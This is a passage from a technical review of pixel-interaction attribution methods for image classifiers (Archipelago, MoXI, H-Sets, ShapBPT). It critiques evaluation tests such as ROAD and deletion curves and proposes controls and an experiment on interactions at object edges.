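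It is less clear that interactions were responsible. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the success to second derivatives and state that the scores come strictly from them. But in their published algorithm, second derivatives only select the pixels in each group, and the scores come from first-order gradients along a line from an all-black picture. The search also starts from the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranks highest, so an ordinary attribution method may already have found the patch.

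The same idea could be applied to the edge measurements by training two ViTs on identical pictures of digits with patches, one to classify the digit and the other to classify the patch. Contrast would be the same for both. If the pattern at the digit's outline reflects what a network has learned, it should be much weaker in the ViT trained to classify patches. This design also addresses Yona and Greenfeld's objection, because the digit is no longer the only thing in the picture.

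### Controls for an edge result

A claim that classifiers treat object boundaries specially needs at least five controls:

| Control | Result that would point to the image | Tested on pairwise pixel interactions? |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in every layer | Edges are still weakest | No known test |
| An edge detector as baseline | The detector's output predicts the map as well as the trained classifier's other maps do | No known test |
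| Matched contrast | Outlines and equally sharp edges inside a texture give the same values | No known test |
| Several reference values | The ranking of regions follows the contrast product | Only zero and the mean, by Singhvi and colleagues |
| Boundary labels drawn by people | The pattern follows luminance edges, not the labelled outlines | Not reported |

The comparison should use several sets of random weights, because one random network may be unusual. It should also include signed interactions for a single class, because the 2018 experiments showed that a map of absolute values can look much the same after the signs have become random.

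To match contrast, one could divide each second difference by (*xᵢ* − *r*)(*xⱼ* − *r*), which gives the average mixed derivative between the reference and the picture. In a greyscale image this removes the contrast term exactly, but it fails where pixels are close to the reference. On MNIST, it would multiply any sampling error by about 1.3 inside a stroke and by about 59 in the background. Choosing pairs with similar products instead avoids this problem. MNIST has few such pairs and hardly any edges inside textures, so the comparison needs photographs of striped or spotted objects, with outlines drawn by people who have not seen the interaction maps.

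## How interaction methods compare with other attribution methods

Most interaction methods for images produce a saliency map, which researchers compare with maps from methods that score each pixel separately. Interaction methods often, but not always, do better on the usual tests, and those tests have flaws. The outlines in some maps come partly from algorithms that divide the picture into regions without using the classifier. No known comparison covers edges, foregrounds and backgrounds separately.

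### Removing and restoring pixels

A deletion curve plots the classifier's score or accuracy as pixels are removed from the full picture in order of attribution, highest first. An insertion curve starts from a fully masked picture and restores the pixels in the same order. If a map is faithful, the deletion curve should fall quickly and the insertion curve should rise quickly.

Removing pixels leaves unfamiliar holes, which can themselves lower the score. An older test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), therefore trains a new classifier on pictures with the holes in them. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed that retraining creates another problem, because the shape of a hole can reveal the class.

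In their example, a classifier predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new classifier learns to predict the side from the hole and stays accurate, which makes the map look useless.

Rong and colleagues express this in terms of mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For the class *C*, the shape of the hole *M* and the filled-in picture *x′*,

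*I*(*x′*; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x′* | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x′*).

The left side determines how accurate the new classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure, and it is 0 in the example. The hole provides 1 bit, enough to choose between two equally likely classes. The last term is 0 because the hole is plainly visible in the picture. The total is therefore 1 bit, all from the hole.

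Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so that the removed areas are hard to see. This also makes retraining unnecessary, which saves up to 99% of the computation. They report that with ROAD, the ranking of attribution methods depends much less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

The shape of the removed region matters especially for maps that follow outlines. If a map marks a duck exactly, replacing the marked pixels with grey leaves a grey duck, which a classifier that uses outlines might still recognise. In an insertion test, the same map produces a cut-out duck, which might be easier to recognise than a ragged piece of the photograph. Following the outline could therefore worsen a map's score on a deletion test and improve it on an insertion test.

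ROAD avoids the grey duck problem but probably has its own bias. It fills in removed pixels using their neighbours. In a smooth area, this restores almost the original colour, so removal changes little even if the classifier relies on that colour. Removing pixels from an edge or a detailed texture changes the picture more. Other things being equal, ROAD should therefore favour maps that mark edges and detail over maps that mark smooth surfaces.

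### Sparsity and overlap with objects

Sparsity measures how strongly a map concentrates its scores on a few pixels. Mehrotra and colleagues, who developed H-Sets, measure it with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if one pixel has the entire score. A sparse map is easier to read but not necessarily correct, since a map that gives the entire score to a random pixel also has a Gini index close to 1.

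The design of a method can also determine how sparse its attributions are. H-Sets marks at most five groups of 2,000 pixels on ImageNet. At least 80% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image therefore score zero, so the Gini index is at least about 0.80 whatever the network has learned.

Another common measure is the overlap between a map's highest-scoring pixels and a mask of the object, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) calculates this overlap for every number of pixels and reports the maximum and the average. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, even a random map has a maximum of 0.25, because selecting the whole picture counts. For an object of that size, the average is 0.47 for a perfect match and about 0.18 for a random map.

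An attribution map can overlap perfectly with the object and still be unfaithful, because the classifier may use the background. Suppose a picture has 100 squares, 20 showing a duck and 80 showing water, and the classifier's "duck" score is the share of the water that is visible. A map that marks the 20 duck squares has a perfect overlap of 1, but removing those squares leaves the score at 1.00. A map that marks 20 water squares is faithful despite an overlap of 0, because removing them lowers the score to 0.75.

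Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may not rely on the object, but argue that this does not bias the comparison because every method is tested under the same conditions. However, a method that always outlined the most prominent object would still have an advantage, even if it never ran the classifier. In their test on Swin, a type of ViT, every other method gave considerable weight to the background. Rashid and colleagues describe the resulting maps as more confused, but the maps may be right if Swin uses the background.

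Another test used an artificial classifier whose score is the visible share of the object. The correct attribution is therefore the object itself, so overlap with the object is a fair measure. But this classifier is additive, so the test can't show whether a method handles interactions. The test also favors methods whose regions already follow the object's outline.

### Integrated Gradients and GradCAM

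Integrated Gradients gives each pixel the score

(*xᵢ* − *rᵢ*) ∫ ∂*f*(*r* + *α*(*x* − *r*))/∂*xᵢ* d*α*,

with *α* running from 0 to 1. It fades the picture in from a reference image *r*, averages the pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the reference.

Integrated Gradients gives each pixel a single number that includes its share of any interactions. If the classifier's score is 4*xy*, with both pixels at 1 and a reference of 0, each pixel gets 2. The total is correct, but the pixels would get the same numbers for 2*x* + 2*y*, where they don't interact. Single-feature maps can therefore do well on deletion tests even if the classifier depends heavily on interactions.

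GradCAM produces a coarser map. In a CNN, it takes the output maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the class score responds to it, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the picture. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet has only 7 by 7 positions for a 224 by 224 pixel picture, so the map can show roughly where an object is but not its outline.

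### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which finds groups of interacting superpixels and scores each group. For every pair of superpixels, it calculates the second difference twice, once with the rest of the picture visible and once with the rest masked, and averages the squares of the two values.

Archipelago squares interactions so that positive and negative ones do not cancel. In a majority vote among three people, the Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, but Archipelago's measure is 1.

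But two contexts are not always enough. In a majority vote among five people, two voters cannot change the result if the other three all vote no or all vote yes. Archipelago's measure is therefore 0 in both contexts, although the two voters do interact when one or two of the others vote yes. Tsang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that interactions are unlikely to require a particular mix of several visible and masked features.

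Before squaring, Archipelago divides each second difference by the two features' distances from their reference values. On images, the method codes superpixels as 1 when visible and 0 when masked, so both distances are 1 and the division changes nothing. If the features were single pixels, the division would remove the effect of contrast, which could otherwise make edges look different in an interaction map.

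Archipelago next merges pairs that share a superpixel. If a duck's head interacts with its neck and the neck with its body, all three form one group. The group's score is the classifier's output with only that group visible, minus its output for the fully masked picture.

Tsang and colleagues chose this score because second differences can be misleading as attributions. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" are partly redundant evidence of a negative opinion, so their second difference is positive, and a map of interactions would mark the two negative words as positive evidence.

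Archipelago's score has the opposite limitation. If neither of two features gives a score of 0 and both together give 4, the group scores 4 whatever each feature does alone:

| Pair | Score with either one alone | Second difference | Archipelago's group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Needed together | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Redundant | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Archipelago uses interactions to choose the groups, but its map shows how important each group is. A bright region in such a map doesn't correspond to a high value in the maps of Singhvi and colleagues.

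### MoXI

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (2024) introduced MoXI, which selects patches one at a time. Its insertion version starts from a fully masked picture, tries every patch, and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence in the class. It then tries each remaining patch alongside those already chosen. The gain from adding a patch is its effect on its own plus its interaction with the chosen patches. If two patches show the same feather, the second may have a large effect on its own but add nothing to the first, because their negative interaction cancels that effect.

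The deletion version starts from the full picture and repeatedly deletes the patch whose removal lowers the confidence most. For 196 patches, either version needs at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the network.

An example with a small ViT and a picture of a duck on the sea shows how the two versions of MoXI differ. The insertion version selected patches of both the duck and the sea, while the deletion version and the other methods compared selected only the duck. The table gives the network's confidence in the correct class at three successive stages. Attention rollout is a method for ViTs that estimates each patch's influence from the weights that control the exchange of information.

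| Method | Confidence as patches are added | Confidence as patches are removed |
|---|---|---|
| MoXI | 0.76, 0.94, 0.99 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Shapley values | 0.06, 0.02, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.70, 0.49 |
| GradCAM and attention rollout | Never above 0.03 | Never below 0.93 |

MoXI's insertion map comes from searching for a small set of patches that is enough for the classification, and its deletion map from searching for a small set whose removal changes the classification. If either of a duck's eyes were enough to identify it, insertion would need only one eye, but deletion would have to remove both. If the maps were scored by their overlap with a mask of the duck, the insertion map would score lower, even though its patches produced the highest confidence.

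The researchers may be right that the duck and the sea act in synergy, but the selection of sea patches does not prove it. MoXI chooses patches by their total gain, so it could also select a sea patch that raised the confidence equally with or without the duck. As with the merganser in the *Taxonomy*, checking for synergy would require separate scores for the bird and the sea.

Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the ViT had classified correctly, keeping only about 4% of the patches, selected with MoXI, gave 90% accuracy. Keeping the same share gave 25% with Shapley values, 4% with attention rollout and 2% with GradCAM. Removing 10% of the patches lowered accuracy to 16% with MoXI, but only to about 79% with GradCAM or attention rollout.

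Gaps of this size are unsurprising because MoXI chooses patches by nearly the same measure that the curves plot. It also uses a separate order for each test, while GradCAM, attention rollout and Shapley values use one order for both. The researchers partly addressed the dependence on masking by covering the selected patches with noise or fog instead, and covering MoXI's patches again reduced accuracy the most.

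A more informative comparison is with a version of MoXI that ranks patches only by their effects on an otherwise masked picture. This version's curves were worse than those of the full method, which suggests that accounting for interactions helps. The researchers also tested this on pictures of four MNIST digits, where the label is the sum of the distinct digits, so a picture with 9, 9, 5 and 3 has the label 17. Ranking the digits separately selects both nines first, while MoXI selects 9, 5 and 3, which add up to 17 without the second nine.

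MoXI did better on this task, but according to the supplement to *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, the largest digit appeared twice in every test picture. This is the most favourable case for a method that avoids duplicates.

### H-Sets

H-Sets, from 2026, works with pixels instead of patches. It divides the picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model. It starts a group with the pixel that Integrated Gradients ranks highest in a region, then adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold. If the group is still too small, it continues from the pixels it has just added. It repeats this in other regions until it has five groups.

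As published, the algorithm adds only pixels with positive second derivatives. It can therefore miss redundant pixels, whose interactions are negative.

The group scores in H-Sets also include effects other than interactions. H-Sets takes random subsets of each group, measures how strongly the classifier responds when each subset changes, and adds up the results. The published formula doesn't subtract the effects of smaller subsets, as a Harsanyi dividend would. For the additive score *x* + *y*, the pair's dividend is 0, but H-Sets would give the pair a positive score. Its maps, like Archipelago's, show the importance of groups selected partly by interaction.

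Mehrotra and colleagues used ROAD to compare the methods on 1,000 correctly classified pictures per test, from ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. They removed the most relevant pixels first and averaged the fall in the classifier's output over all steps, so a higher score is better. For example, if the output starts at 1 and falls to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the score is (0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/4 = 0.35. DeepLIFT, a single-feature method, compares the network's internal activity with its activity for a reference image and traces the difference back to the pixels.

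| Dataset and network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets without segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
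| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

H-Sets ranks first in every row of the main results table, which leaves out DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's scores, given in an appendix, are higher than those of H-Sets for VGG and DenseNet on ImageNet. Integrated Gradients beats the interaction method MoXI in four of the table's eight rows, including three of the four on CUB, so the table doesn't show that interaction methods are better in general.

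The comparison is somewhat unfair to MoXI because Mehrotra and colleagues used its insertion version in a deletion test, which removes the most relevant pixels first. In the duck example, the insertion version would mark some of the sea for early removal, whereas the deletion version would mark mainly the duck.

The evidence for H-Sets is weaker on a second measure, faithfulness correlation. This measures whether removing random sets of pixels changes the class score more when the sets have higher attributions. For ResNet on ImageNet, H-Sets has a correlation of 0.25 and no other method exceeds 0.01. In the other tests, every method's correlation is below 0.15, and most of the differences between methods are small compared with the variation between runs. On DenseNet, Archipelago or another method did better than H-Sets for both datasets.

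The starting pixels also matter. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose them at random but kept the segmentation, the ROAD score for VGG fell from 0.34 to 0.30 on ImageNet and from 0.65 to 0.50 on CUB. Some of the success of H-Sets therefore comes from Integrated Gradients, the single-feature method that H-Sets is supposed to improve on. Isolating the value of the interactions would require keeping the starting pixels and the regions but filling the groups with random pixels from the same region. The published tests don't include this control.

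The improvement is expensive. On an ImageNet picture with VGG, Integrated Gradients took about 0.13 seconds, Archipelago 9, MoXI 21 and H-Sets 24.

### Where the outlines come from

Removing the segmentation from H-Sets lowered its ROAD score for ResNet on ImageNet from 0.26 to 0.18 but hardly changed its scores for the other three networks. On the bird pictures in CUB, three of the four scores fell by 0.04 to 0.09, which took H-Sets from above Integrated Gradients to below it for those three networks.

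It is less clear how far SAM determines the outlines in the maps. Mehrotra and colleagues write that it encourages pixels to merge within the same region. In the published algorithm, however, the regions affect only the choice of starting pixels, and a group can still grow across a region's border. If the published algorithm is complete, SAM spreads the groups over different parts of the picture but does not determine their outlines. ROAD scores can't settle this, which would require comparing the groups' borders with and without SAM.

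ShapBPT relies on the picture more directly. It starts with every pixel as a separate region and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions until only one is left. At each step, it chooses the merger with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter,

calculated for the combined region. In a grey picture, merging two pieces of sky with a range of 0.1, an area of 400 and a perimeter of 80 gives about 36. Merging across a sharp edge with a range of 0.8, an area of 100 and a perimeter of 40 gives about 405. The sky merges first, although its area is larger.

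ShapBPT builds a tree of nested regions before running the classifier. It then starts from the whole picture and repeatedly splits the region with the highest attribution until it has used a fixed number of classifier runs. To score a region, it averages the effect of revealing that region over contexts in which each region split off along the way is either visible or masked, so there are eight contexts after three splits. The classifier's output determines which regions ShapBPT splits and how it colours them, but the possible borders come from the picture.

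These borders follow luminance edges, which don't always match object boundaries. Each stripe of a zebra would tend to become a separate region before the whole animal does. A white cat on snow might merge with the snow, and no later split could then recover its outline.

Rashid and colleagues also tested a version of the same calculation that splits the picture into rectangles. Its maps for the same classifiers looked blockier and covered the objects less well, so the sharper outlines in the ShapBPT maps come from the regions. ShapBPT also did better on insertion and deletion curves. The regions may help it find important pixels with fewer runs of the classifier, but part of this advantage could come from the clean cut-outs they produce.

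In one study, 20 participants ranked the ShapBPT map as the most helpful of four in 51% of cases and the GradCAM map in 33%. Neat outlines make a map easier to understand, but the participants could not independently check which pixels the classifier had used.

| Method | Unit that gets a score | What can put an outline in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | The classifier's gradients and the picture's contrast |
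| GradCAM | Position in a late layer | The classifier's activity, heavily blurred |
| Archipelago | Group of superpixels | The superpixel algorithm |
| MoXI | Patch | Only the edges of a fixed grid |
| H-Sets | Group of pixels | Second derivatives, and possibly SAM |
| ShapBPT | Region of similar colour | The merging of similar neighbouring pixels |

### A test of the edge pattern

None of these comparisons tests whether interactions are weaker at object boundaries than in the foreground and background. Mehrotra and colleagues averaged ROAD over whole images. Rashid and colleagues could have located the boundaries from their object masks, but they used the masks only to measure overlap.

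Attribution tests could help explain why Singhvi and colleagues found that edge pixels interact weakly. If the pixels' effects are nearly additive, the sum of their separate effects should predict the effect of removing several of them together, and this prediction should be less accurate inside the object. If edge pixels merely have weak effects, the prediction could be just as poor at edges as inside the object, relative to the size of the effects.

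To test this, one could divide photographs into a fixed grid of small squares, so that no method receives ready-made outlines. People would draw the object boundaries. Squares that a boundary crosses count as edge, and the rest as foreground or background. One would then remove groups of ten neighbouring squares of the same kind and compare the fall in the class score with the sum of the ten separate falls. Invented numbers show the possible results:

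| Squares removed | Sum of separate falls | Actual joint fall | Error | Error as a share of the joint fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreground | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Edge, if effects are additive | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Edge, if effects are only weak | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 38% |

The absolute error is small in both edge cases, but only additive effects make it small as a share of the joint fall.

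The next step is to measure the interaction between the two squares in each of a group's 45 pairs and add these interactions to the prediction. This should greatly improve the prediction in the foreground but hardly change it at additive edges. If the foreground prediction doesn't improve, larger groups of squares must be interacting. Each group needs 56 runs of the network: ten with one square removed, 45 with two removed and one with all ten removed. With ten groups of each kind, a picture needs 1,681 runs, including one for the unaltered picture.

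The same test applies to Integrated Gradients, GradCAM and the other methods. For each map, one adds up the scores in the ten squares and correlates the totals with the actual falls, separately for edges, foregrounds and backgrounds. This is faithfulness correlation calculated by region, and it would show whether a method with a good average performs poorly at boundaries.

Groups of different kinds should have similar spacing, and the controls for an edge result, such as matched contrast and random weights, apply here too. The design with two networks trained on the same digits and patches would also work with photographs that combine objects with unrelated backgrounds. A map that overlaps heavily with the object should then be faithful for the network that classifies the object but not for the one that classifies the background.
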